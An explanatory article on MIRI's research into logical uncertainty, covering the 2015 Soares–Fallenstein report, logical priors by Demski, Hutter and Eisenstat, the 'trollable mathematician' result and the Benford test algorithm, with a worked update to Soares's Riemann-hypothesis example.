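# MIRI's logical uncertainty research agenda and its relevance to AI alignment

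## What is logical uncertainty, and what did MIRI ask about it?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Someone who has read every line of a computer program may still not know what it will output, and someone who knows the definition of pi may not know its 87,653rd digit. Both have all the facts they need but lack the time or computing power to work out the answer. Probability theory, the usual mathematical tool for handling uncertainty, doesn't cover this kind, and statisticians, philosophers and logicians have been trying to extend it to do so since at least the 1950s.

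In January 2015, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up the problem in a technical report, "Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty". MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep AI systems more capable than humans from doing harm. Soares and Fallenstein argued that such systems would reason under logical uncertainty almost all the time, and that nobody yet had a satisfactory theory of how to do it well.

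### The black box

Soares and Fallenstein's introduction describes a box with one input chute and two output chutes. A ball goes in, passes through a Rube Goldberg machine (a contraption that does a simple job in a needlessly complicated way), and drops out of one of the output chutes. An observer might be unable to predict which one because they don't know what machine is in the box. Soares and Fallenstein called this environmental uncertainty; other writers call it empirical uncertainty. The observer has logical uncertainty if they have the blueprint and understand every part, but still can't tell where the ball will come out because the machine is too complicated to follow through to the end.

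Readers discussing the report online brought up poker, because researchers had just published a method that solved a two-player form of the game. That method deals with environmental uncertainty, such as not knowing which cards the opponent holds. A player who knows the rules and the opponent's cards, but hasn't worked out which hands the opponent can make from those cards, is logically uncertain.

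Logical uncertainty can be resolved by thinking, without any new observation of the outside world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a later MIRI paper, illustrates this by comparing a hidden coin toss with a digit of pi. Finding out how the coin landed requires looking at it, whereas the digit can be calculated. A short program computes the 87,653rd digit almost at once, so uncertainty about it lasts only until someone runs one. For some other computations, no existing machine is fast enough.

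Most real situations involve both empirical and logical uncertainty. An engineer installing new software may be unsure both what state the server is in and what the code will do in any given state. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists predicting the consequences of a plan and working out the implications of an observation as other cases where some of the uncertainty is logical.

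### Why probability theory leaves no room for it

One way to picture a probability is as a share of weight spread over possible worlds. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the worlds in which the claim holds. If claim A implies claim B, then every world where A holds is also a world where B holds, so B has at least as much weight as A:

if A ⇒ B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

This is hard to quarrel with. A card cannot be more likely to be the queen of hearts than to be a heart.

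Garrabrant and colleagues applied the rule to a claim about pi. Let φ stand for "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose φ is true. The definition of pi fixes its digits, so φ is true in every possible world. The implication "if 1+1=2, then φ" therefore always holds, because an implication fails only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The rule then gives Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ). A perfect Bayesian, meaning a reasoner whose probabilities obey the rules exactly, is certain that 1+1=2, so it must also give φ a probability of 1.

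If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation of φ, so Pr(φ) must be 0. The theory therefore allows only 1 or 0, depending on a calculation the reasoner may not have done. Before doing that calculation, most people would think a probability of about one in ten is sensible, but the theory rules it out whether or not the digit is a 7.

Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, doesn't help here. It never moves a probability away from 0 or 1, and the reasoner in this argument starts there, so it has no mathematics left to learn. The argument assumes what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means that anyone who holds a belief also knows everything that follows from it. This assumption causes few problems for dice and coins, where the deductions are easy and the missing information is about the world, but it fails when the deduction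 is the hard part. Garrabrant and colleagues traced recognition of the problem back at least to 1950 and the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 also described the feedback loop of self-improving machines that he called an "intelligence explosion".

The natural fix is to enforce the rule only once the reasoner has proved the implication. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed something like this in 1967, as did the computer scientist Paul Christiano in 2014. But before it finds a proof, the reasoner can give φ a probability of either one in ten or nine in ten, and the fix provides no basis for choosing between them.

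Assigning a probability to a mathematical falsehood and then reasoning in the ordinary way also causes problems. Imagine a bet that pays a million dollars if the 10^100th digit of pi is odd. An agent gives odd and even a probability of one half each, then asks what would follow in each case. One of the cases contradicts arithmetic, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including that the agent wins a billion dollars. Half of a billion is 500 million, so by this reasoning the agent should pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a bet that can return at most one million. A limited reasoner needs a way to consider the false case without drawing every conclusion that logically follows from it.

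### Turning the box into arithmetic

To make the problem precise, researchers usually study probabilities on sentences of formal logic. A sentence is a string of symbols that follows a fixed grammar and makes a definite claim, such as "there is no largest prime number". A theory is a set of axioms from which one can prove or disprove sentences. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover the counting numbers, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof is a finite list of sentences, ending with the one to be proved, in which each sentence is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Disproving a sentence means proving its negation.

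Arithmetic may look like an odd place to discuss balls and chutes, but its language is rich enough to describe any machine whose workings one can specify in discrete steps. The translation goes roughly like this. Give every possible state of the machine (where the ball is, how each lever stands) its own number. The blueprint then becomes a numerical rule that takes the present state to the next one. A complete run of the machine is a list of states, and a single number can encode a whole list, for instance by using the states as exponents of successive primes: 2^a × 3^b × 5^c and so on. Now consider the sentence:

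"There is a number h that encodes a run which starts with the ball in the input chute, follows the rule at every step, and ends with the ball in the top chute."

This sentence mentions only numbers, and it is true if and only if the ball leaves by the top chute. Soares and Fallenstein relied on the existence of such sentences to argue that uncertainty about logical sentences was a useful place to start. They were less sure how well such uncertainty captures the reasoning of a realistic agent, and thought research would eventually have to move beyond sentences.

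As long as the ball is certain to come out somewhere, PA can settle this sentence. The proof or disproof is little more than a step-by-step record of the run, and the only obstacle is its length. But Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, from the 1930s, imply that if PA is consistent, there are sentences it can neither prove nor disprove, which logicians call undecidable. The claim that PA is consistent is one. A machine that runs forever can give rise to others, because PA may have no proof that it never stops. More computing can't produce a proof where none exists, so a reasoner that relies on PA needs probabilities for undecidable sentences as well as for decidable ones it hasn't yet settled, and it has no general method for telling the two apart.

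### A doubt that deduction removed

A reader of the 2015 report asked what it meant to know how a machine works without knowing what it will do. Soares gave the example of a program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that uses fewer than a googol symbols, then prints either "proof found" or "no proof found". The code would be short and anyone who knew the programming language could understand it, but in 2015 nobody knew which of the two outputs was logically impossible.

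In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeros of a certain function, which bear on the spacing of the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis became one of the most famous unproved claims in mathematics, with a good deal of evidence in its favor. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their 2016 paper with it because mathematicians hold degrees of belief in such conjectures and revise them. They also used the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, mathematicians were tempted to raise their confidence in that conjecture, but had no principled way to say by how much.

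On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog. They had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

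That settles Soares's example, at least if the program searches for proofs in Lean's logic. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave the size of the complete exported proof as 61,570,595,788 bytes. This is about 6 × 10^10, enormous for a proof but nowhere near 10^100. A proof within the limit exists, so the program, given enough time, would print "proof found". The other output had been impossible all along. (The choice of theory matters. Lean's logic is stronger than PA, and if the program were looking only for proofs in PA, Alpöge's proof would not by itself settle what it prints.)

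Alpöge and Claude reached this answer by reasoning that used no measurement of the physical world and no premise that was unavailable in 2015. Nobody got it by running the program, because a blind search through every string of even a hundred symbols is far beyond any computer. Most people learned of the result from the news and had to trust that the checkers and the computers they ran on were working properly. They therefore had some environmental uncertainty as well as logical uncertainty, and the two usually occur together.

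### The report and its two questions

MIRI released the paper on January 9, 2015, in a notice titled *New report*, and described it there as the third of six reports setting out the institute's research agenda. The first two covered corrigibility (designing AI systems that do not resist correction) and decision theory. In their overview of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein distinguished three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying goals that are beneficial, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their mistakes.

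Logical uncertainty belongs to the first of these, "highly reliable agent designs", alongside three other topics. Realistic world-models concerns agents that learn about and act in a world that contains them. Decision theory concerns what makes an action the best available. Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, concerns how an agent can reason about a smarter agent. MIRI believed all three would need some account of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

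Soares introduced the 2015 report as mostly a motivation for the topic and a summary of the field, with one very minor new technical result, and referred readers who wanted more mathematics to a paper Christiano had published the year before. When a reader suspected that the report's terms were made up, Soares replied that one could trace the topic back to George Boole in 1854 and Jacob Bernoulli in 1713.

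The report divided the problem into two questions. The first was what a reasoner is considering when it considers something logically impossible. Anyone who considers both chutes possible for a machine whose workings they know is doing this, since the machine can send the ball to only one. Soares and Fallenstein called such a case an impossible possibility. One reader objected that the phrase sounded like a contradiction, and another suggested "logically impossible epistemic possibility", which is more exact but much clumsier.

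The standard answer in the literature is that a possibility is a complete and consistent assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence of the language. A limited reasoner cannot fully check an assignment for consistency, so Soares and Fallenstein suggested that it could admit any assignment that looks consistent so far and discard it on finding a contradiction. In the box example, the reasoner would begin with some assignments in which "the ball leaves by the top chute" is true and others in which it is false. As it traces the machine's workings, it finds contradictions in the incorrect kind and discards those assignments, until only the correct kind is left. This also prevents the absurd bet on pi, because by the time the reasoner has found the contradiction from which it could derive a billion-dollar prize, it has already discarded the case that contained it.

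The second question was how much probability to give each impossible possibility before the reasoner has ruled any of them out. Soares and Fallenstein called this initial assignment a logical prior. They thought that refining a logical prior to get better and better probabilities for given sentences contained the whole problem of logical uncertainty "in miniature".

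## What should a logically uncertain reasoner's probabilities look like?

A reasoner with unlimited time would know everything its theory can prove or disprove, so its probabilities are a natural standard for judging a limited reasoner's. In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman worked out a formal description of such ideal probabilities. Researchers now call them coherent, and they meet three conditions:

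1. Every sentence that the theory proves has probability 1.
2. Every sentence that the theory disproves has probability 0.
3. For any sentences φ and ψ, Pr(φ) = Pr(φ and ψ) + Pr(φ and not ψ).

Under the third condition, for example, the chance of rain equals the chance of rain with wind plus the chance of rain without wind. The rule about implication follows from the three conditions. If the theory proves that φ implies ψ, then it disproves "φ and not ψ", which therefore has probability 0. This means φ has the same probability as "φ and ψ", so ψ must be at least as probable as φ.

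Every coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences is equivalent to a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories. A complete theory contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation, and the probability of φ is the total probability of the theories that contain φ. PA has infinitely many completions. Some contain "PA is consistent" and others contain its negation, because PA neither proves nor disproves that sentence.

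### Crossing out assignments

Soares and Fallenstein proposed that a limited reasoner can approximate coherent probabilities by discarding contradictory assignments. In the Rube Goldberg machine example, let A be "the last lever is up when the ball reaches it" and B be "the ball leaves by the top chute". Before tracing any of the machine, the reasoner gives all four combinations of true and false equal weight.

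| A | B | At the start | After proving "A implies B" | After disproving A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| false | false | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The reasoner first works out that a raised lever always sends the ball to the top chute. That rules out the second row, and its weight moves to the other three. Next it traces the earlier part of the machine and finds that the lever is down, which rules out the first row. Once it works out what a lowered lever does, only one row will be left.

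The first step also lowered the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3, although the reasoner had learned only what would happen if the lever were up, not whether it was up. This drop is correct by the rules of probability, but it later turned out to cause serious trouble.

### Three priors

Equal weights work for two sentences but not for a whole language. PA has infinitely many axioms because its principle of induction adds one for each property the language can express. If a reasoner flipped a fair coin for every sentence, the probability that all the axioms came out true would be zero, and no amount of updating can raise a probability of zero. Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked for a logical prior that puts some weight on the completions of PA and that a computer can approximate.

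In 2012 Abram Demski, who later worked at MIRI, proposed a way to assign prior probabilities to sentences by drawing them at random. Each sentence has a fixed chance of being drawn. The procedure draws a sentence, adds it to a list if it is consistent with those already there, discards it otherwise, and repeats this forever. The prior probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up on the list. Checking consistency perfectly would take a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops, because a contradiction may take arbitrarily many deductions to reach. But a real computer can get closer and closer to the right probability by searching longer for contradictions. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, describes a modified version that draws programs instead of single sentences. Each program prints a list of sentences,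 possibly an endless one, so a single draw can add all of PA's axioms.

At a MIRI workshop, Paul Christiano pointed out a weakness of the lottery. Suppose the list already contains the fact that exactly one of the sentences a, b and c is true. Counting the cases gives each a probability of 1/3. But if a comes up before b and c, both a and its negation are still consistent with the list, and the lottery is equally likely to draw either, so a gets 1/2. If short sentences come up more often and a is much shorter than b and c, a will usually come up first. Similarly, a reasoner might know that a property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100 and still give a particular number a probability of about 0.5 of having it. One participant in the discussion disagreed, arguing that simple rules such as "every number not divisible by 10 has the property" would carry more weight than theories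 that settle the numbers one at a time. That doesn't help if the property looks random instead of following a simple rule.

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a prior that could also learn general laws from their instances. They required it to meet a condition of Gaifman's:

Pr(ψ holds for every number) = the limit, as n grows, of Pr(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

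To get this, they spread weight over interpretations, which are fully specified mathematical worlds where each sentence is either true or false. They used only interpretations in which, roughly, any law that holds for every object with a name holds for all objects. They also wanted every sentence that is true in at least one such interpretation to have a probability above zero. One way to meet both requirements is to list those sentences, pick an interpretation in which each is true, and give the interpretations weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

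This is easy to define but impossible to carry out. In arithmetic the named objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so picking a suitable interpretation amounts to knowing every truth about these numbers. Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no program can even approximate the prior of Hutter and colleagues.

Christiano proposed another logical prior in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein judged that neither his nor Demski's was fully satisfactory. They said this was partly because nobody yet knew which properties a logical prior should have, or which it could have.

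### Properties that can't all hold

By 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues had collected seventeen properties that writers going back to the 1950s and earlier thought good reasoning about logic should have. The basic one is computable approximability, which means that some program should be able to produce the probabilities and refine them as it runs. Another is coherence in the limit, which means that the probabilities the program converges to should satisfy Gaifman's three conditions.

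A reasoner can be coherent in the limit and still have badly inconsistent probabilities before then. Suppose a program outputs one number for each input, and the reasoner is considering the claims "on input 7 it outputs 0" and "on input 7 it outputs 1". It could be certain of both until it ran the program, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. Approximate coherence rules this out: once the reasoner sees that the claims exclude each other, their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even if it can't yet tell whether either is true.

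A reasoner that knows nothing more specific should also base its probabilities on how often similar claims are true. If it has no quick way to compute a distant digit of pi, it should assign a probability of about 10% to that digit being a 7. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) reported that the institute's researchers had found ways to respect provable relations early and ways to learn frequencies like this one, but had difficulty doing both at once.

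Cromwell's law, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, says to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. Non-dogmatism extends this rule to limited reasoners, which often can't tell which statements those are and so should reserve 0 and 1 for sentences they have disproved or proved. Under Gaifman inductivity, a reasoner's confidence in a universal claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", should approach certainty as it checks more and more instances and they all hold.

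Others on the list are that claims given 30% should turn out true about 30% of the time, that the method should run fast enough to use, and that it should let old evidence support new ideas. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and they still counted it in the theory's favor. A perfect Bayesian would already have weighed that evidence against every possible theory, so nothing would be left to count. (The list also includes trusting one's future beliefs and answering counterpossible questions, which bear more directly on AI.)

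Strict non-dogmatism and Gaifman inductivity conflict on the sentence "PA is consistent". If the sentence is true, PA can prove for each number separately that it doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction, so Gaifman inductivity requires giving the sentence probability 1. But PA can't prove the general claim, so strict non-dogmatism requires a probability below 1.

Relaxing non-dogmatism, so that it only forbids giving probability 0 to a true sentence, still leaves a conflict. Sawin and Demski proved that computable approximability, non-dogmatism, Gaifman inductivity and a very weak form of coherence can't hold together. A sentence that refers to its own probability shows why. Suppose a program assigns probabilities step by step, and use Gödel's technique for self-reference to construct the following sentence G:

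"For every k and every n, there is a step after step n at which the program gives G a probability below 1/k."

Suppose G is false. Then for some k and n, the program gives G a probability of at least 1/k at every step after step n. Running the program can verify each instance of this universal claim, so a Gaifman-inductive reasoner becomes certain of it. But the claim implies that G is false, so even a weakly coherent reasoner must let the probability of G fall to 0, which contradicts the lower bound of 1/k.

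So G is true, which means its probability drops below every positive number again and again. If the probability settles anywhere, it settles at 0, and the reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false. The reasoner can't have a disproof of G, provided that its theory proves only truths.

Garrabrant and colleagues noted that full coherence in the limit, computable approximability and Gaifman inductivity are incompatible, even without non-dogmatism, so any proposal has to give up at least one of them. The prior of Hutter and colleagues gives up approximability, while Demski's lottery and Garrabrant and colleagues' method both give up Gaifman inductivity. Giving up Gaifman inductivity seems better for anyone who wants to learn about real machines. A reasoner without it can still gain confidence in a general law as it sees more instances hold, but it can't count on reaching certainty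 without a proof, and mathematicians are in the same position with any open conjecture.

One reader of Soares's 2015 announcement doubted that testing priors this way made sense. A prior can have properties that its computable approximation lacks, and a reasoner uses only the approximation, so the reader thought researchers should examine the limit of the whole algorithm. Soares agreed on that last point, but he saw the desirable properties as a test of whether an idea was worth looking into, and he expected researchers to develop a prior and its approximation together.

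### Updating on theorems

No computer can calculate a coherent prior outright. If one could, a program could calculate each sentence's probability and label the sentence "provable" if the probability is above 1/2 and "disprovable" otherwise. The program would always stop, and it would be right about every sentence that PA proves or disproves. Logicians have shown that no such program exists.

The obvious fix is to allow some incoherence at first. The reasoner starts with a computable prior that obeys only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", then updates by Bayes' theorem on each theorem it proves. Each update removes some inconsistent assignments, as in the table above, and one might expect the probabilities to settle on sensible values.

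They need not settle at all. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski showed that someone who chooses which proofs to reveal, and never reveals a false one, can push the reasoner's probabilities up and down forever. The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credited mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that the prior gives no theorem a probability of zero. It works for any sentence x that the reasoner is unsure about:

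1. Some theorem t has a probability of 1/2 or less, given x. Otherwise the reasoner's probabilities given x would sort the provable sentences from the disprovable ones, which no computable rule can do.
2. Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t". The troll reveals a proof of it.
3. The reasoner removes every case in which x is true and t is false. That is at least half of x's weight and none of the weight of "not x", so the odds of x fall by at least half.
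4. The updated probabilities are still computable, so there is another theorem to use, and the troll can repeat the trick.

If x starts at even odds, ten rounds lower its probability to 1 in 1,025 or less. The troll can then do the same to "not x", which raises the probability of x again, and can keep alternating as long as x is neither proved nor disproved. The table shows one such round, in which the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

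Demski compared it to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof relies on the axiom of choice, and some people trust the axiom less after seeing what follows from it. That is a reasonable response to one surprising consequence, but a computable reasoner always has more surprises ahead, some supporting each answer to any question it hasn't settled.

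This matters even if a reasoner's beliefs about undecidable sentences hardly do, because the troll can also manipulate its beliefs about sentences it will later prove or disprove, and can make it very confident of the wrong answer in the meantime. Demski worried less about hostile outsiders than about reasoners that mislead themselves through the order in which they happen to look for proofs. He also showed that updating on "t has a proof", instead of on t itself, doesn't remove the problem. A follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, sketched a result suggesting that such manipulation is fairly easy.

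### Eisenstat's prior

During a discussion at MIRI, someone suggested that the reasoner erred by ignoring where its information came from. If someone hands you only red balls from a pit, your conclusion about the pit should depend on whether that person chose them by color. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that takes some of this into account.

Eisenstat kept Demski's lottery but weakened the consistency check. A new sentence only has to be consistent with the earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can check with a truth table. He also treated the order of the draws as the order in which proofs arrive. When the fifth proof establishes φ, the reasoner updates on "the fifth sentence drawn was φ", which contains more information than "φ is true".

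This limits what a troll can do. Let μ(x) be the chance that a single draw from the full set of sentences is x. As long as the proofs so far don't settle x, the next draw has at least a μ(x) chance of being x and at least a μ(not x) chance of being "not x", so the probability of x stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x). If both chances are 0.01, no sequence of proofs can push the probability of x below 1% or above 99% without settling x.

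The probabilities also converge, even for sentences that never get a proof or disproof. For any such sentence, one can choose a finite set of other unsettled sentences so large that the lottery will almost certainly reach the sentence or its negation before it draws an unsettled sentence from outside the set. After enough proofs have arrived, no new relations within the set will appear, and news about anything outside it barely matters. The final probabilities depend only on which theorems arrive, and not on their order. If all of PA's theorems arrive, the result is coherent. (It then can't be Gaifman inductive, because of the conflict described above.)

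So a reasoner that updates by Bayes' theorem can avoid the oscillation, but the guarantee is weak. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's explanation of the result, pointed out that the chances μ must add up to 1 over infinitely many sentences. Fewer than a hundred sentences can have a chance above 1%, so for nearly all sentences the limits allow swings from below 1% to above 99%. Another reader found the solution "a bit cheaty", because the reasoner always expects the next theorem to be drawn with the same fixed chances. After a long run of theorems of one kind, it doesn't expect more of that kind than before, so it is ill-suited to learning frequencies such as the one-in-ten rate of 7s in pi.

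Appel tried to extend the prior so that it could learn rules from the theorems it had seen. His version draws programs that accept or reject lists of sentences, and drops any program that rejects the theorems proved so far or takes too long. But he found that a rule can fit everything up to some point and then reject both a sentence and its negation, so the reasoner comes to expect even a good rule to stop applying eventually. Appel also thought the truth-table check was too demanding, since people can be uncertain about a complicated formula made only of "and", "or" and "not", and Eisenstat's prior doesn't allow that. Demski still regarded logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues had published in 2016, as the "gold standard". Trolls can't manipulate it in this way and it learns frequencies, though it isn't exactly Bayesian.

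## What is the Benford test, and what did passing it achieve?

Eisenstat's prior does badly at learning frequencies, but three years earlier, researchers working with MIRI had found a way to handle that part of the problem. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed a test of whether a method can learn frequencies and described an algorithm that passes it.

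Researchers had mostly studied what happens to the probability of a single sentence as a program keeps computing. Under that approach, the program could output nonsense until it found a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues instead gave the program a deadline for each sentence and let it output only one probability per sentence. They studied what those probabilities approach along an endless list of harder and harder sentences.

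### Benford's law and the test

Benford's law describes the first digits of many naturally occurring collections of numbers. The first digit is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. Six of the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, begin with 1.

The test uses powers of 3 that are far too large to write out. In arrow notation, 3↑k means 3^k, and 3↑²k means a tower of k threes, each the exponent of the one below it. Every further arrow repeats the previous operation in the same way, which makes the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 grow extremely fast:

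- 3↑¹3 = 3^3 = 27
- 3↑²3 = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑³3 = a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes

The last digit of the third number is 7, which is easy to work out, but Garrabrant and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever know its first digit. Someone who had to guess quickly whether the first digit is a 1 could do no better than treat the number as a typical power of 3 and give a probability of 30%.

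A method passes the Benford test if the probability it gives to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" approaches log10(2), about 0.30103, as n grows. The deadline for computing each probability can be extremely long, but the deadlines can't grow faster than a function with some fixed number of arrows. Since n is the number of arrows in 3↑ⁿ3, these numbers eventually outgrow any such deadline.

### What counts as looking random

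A program can pass this test without learning anything if its programmer hard-codes 0.30103 as the answer to every sentence of this form. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore defined a generalized Benford test, in which a single program has to find the right probability for every sequence of sentences that looks like flips of a biased coin.

Having the right overall frequency isn't enough for a sequence to look like coin flips. Suppose 30% of the sentences in a sequence are true, but 60% of the even-numbered ones are true and none of the odd-numbered ones are. A probability of 0.3 would then be a poor answer for every sentence in it. The definition of an irreducible pattern excludes sequences like this. It applies to an infinite set of sentences that a program can recognize quickly, each of which has a proof or a disproof. Let W be any program that picks out some of these sentences within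 the deadline, let k(W) be its length in bits, and let r be the share of true sentences among the first m that it picks. The set is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m of at least 3,

|r − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

No fast program can pick out a subset of the sentences where the frequency stays away from p. The bound on how far the frequency can be from p shrinks as m, the number of sentences picked out, grows, about as fast as the running average of real coin flips settles down. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are so many of them that some will pick out a lucky run by chance. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a sequence of actual coin flips would satisfy the bound with probability 1.

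Garrabrant and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern with probability log10(2). Powers of 3 in general are known to follow Benford's law, but this doesn't prove the conjecture, because the test uses only a tiny selection of them. If the conjecture is false, an algorithm can pass the generalized test and still fail the original one. That would matter little for the approach, since any other fast-growing sequence that follows Benford's law could replace this one.

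### The algorithm

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in the conference version of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, described the algorithm as a search for a reference class, meaning a group of similar sentences whose record can guide the prediction. The sentences belong to the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and each has a number. To assign a probability to sentence N, the algorithm does the following:

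1. It considers the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. Call the candidate P.
2. It considers every short program X that accepts sentence N before the deadline. The sentences X accepts are a possible reference class.
3. It considers every short program Y that also accepts sentence N. Y is a challenger, which narrows the class to the sentences that both programs accept.
4. It goes through those sentences in order, looking for a proof or disproof of each, and stops at the first one it can't settle in time. Q is the number it has settled, and F is the share of them that are true.
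5. It gives the combination a score, where lower is better and K is a program's length in bits:

max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ).

The first term penalizes complicated reference classes. The second grows when P is far from the frequency that the challenger found, especially if the challenger is simple and there are many cases. For each P, the algorithm matches every Y with the X that gives the lowest score, then records the highest of these scores. It outputs the P with the lowest recorded score.

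As an example with one X and one Y, let F = 0.30, K(X) = 10 and K(Y) = 5. The logarithms are natural.

| Cases settled (Q) | Score of P = 0.30 | Score of P = 0.31 | Score of P = 0.50 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 24.7 | 0.22 |
| 100,000,000 | 10 | 11.7 | 234.3 | 0.29 |

With 10,000 cases, the second term is below 10 for every candidate, so they all tie. The algorithm keeps the first one it tried, which is 0. A person who saw 3,000 true sentences out of 10,000 would do much better. More cases rule out more candidates, and the output approaches 0.30 from below.

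The proof that this always works uses Z, the program that recognizes the irreducible pattern, first as the reference class X and then as the challenger Y. When X is Z and P is as close to p as the candidates allow, the definition of an irreducible pattern limits how far any subset can stray, so no challenger can push the score above a certain constant C. The winning score therefore never exceeds C. When Y is Z and P is wrong by at least some fixed amount, any X longer than C bits scores above C because of its length. There are only finitely many shorter X, and for each of them the second term passes C once enough cases are settled. From some point on, every candidate that is wrong by that amount loses.

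If T(N) is the deadline for the short programs, the whole calculation takes time proportional to at most T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N). The factor N⁴ comes from trying about N values each for P, X, Y and the earlier sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues did not consider the algorithm practical, and offered it as proof that a method could have the property.

### An earlier attempt that rewarded the wrong thing

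A more obvious approach borrows from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers all possible programs and favors short ones that fit the data so far. The post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a version with time limits. It draws random programs, preferring short ones, until one correctly answers every question whose answer is known. It then uses that program to answer the next question. One would expect this method to favor programs that give the Benford probability, since they do better on the Benford sentences and no worse on the rest.

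The method goes wrong because it rewards programs for getting everything right together, which favors programs whose answers depend on one another. Let A be "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" and let B be the same claim about a vastly larger n. Suppose the sentence "A if and only if B" comes up before the programs have time to work out either part. The right probability is 0.301² + 0.699², or about 58%. By the time B comes up, the programs can calculate A. If A is true, a program that output "true" for "A if and only if B" can keep a perfect record only if B is also true, so it now outputs "true" for B. The method therefore gives B a probability of about 58% (or 42% if A is false), when it should still be 30%.

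A commenter pointed out that a program could avoid this by coordinating its answers with an earlier guess about A. The post's author fixed the example by restricting the questions to B and "A if and only if B", and still expected the method to fail on the full list of sentences, but had no proof. The 2015 algorithm avoids this incentive because it evaluates each probability on one reference class at a time.

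### What passing left undone

The algorithm gives each sentence only one probability, but adding double negations to a sentence produces an endless list of equivalent sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the probabilities along this list approach 1 if the original sentence is provable and 0 if it is disprovable. If the original sentence is undecidable, the probabilities may not converge. The 2015 paper left open whether any method could pass the generalized test and also converge on a probability for every sentence, and whether those probabilities could be coherent.

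Undecidable sentences also cause trouble when mixed with decidable ones. The algorithm stops counting when it reaches a sentence it can't settle. If it counted only the settled sentences, it would overestimate how often sentences are true whenever true sentences tend to have shorter proofs than false ones have disproofs. But a single undecidable sentence then stops the count permanently. *Benford Test with Gaps* suggests that stopping this way may also be why such algorithms aren't coherent, and proposes a test in which some sentences are undecidable. If one third are true, one third false and one third undecidable, the probability only has to end up between 1/3 and 2/3. The post's author knew of no algorithm that passed.

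The post shows that no method can always meet a stronger requirement, that the probability approach 1/2, the share of true sentences among the decidable ones. Suppose the nth undecidable sentence is replaced with "either the original sentence is true, or this method gives a probability below 3/5 at least n times". If the method goes below 3/5 only finitely often, the replacement changes only finitely many sentences, so the probabilities must still approach 1/2. But that would put them below 3/5 infinitely often, which is a contradiction. The method must therefore go below 3/5 infinitely often, which makes every replaced sentence true. Two thirds of the whole sequence is then true, so the probabilities should approach 2/3, but they can't because they keep falling below 3/5.

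### Two properties, two methods

By April 2016, MIRI had stronger results on both learning frequencies and respecting logical relations, but they were in separate papers that used very different methods. The methods that worked for one did not appear to help with the other.

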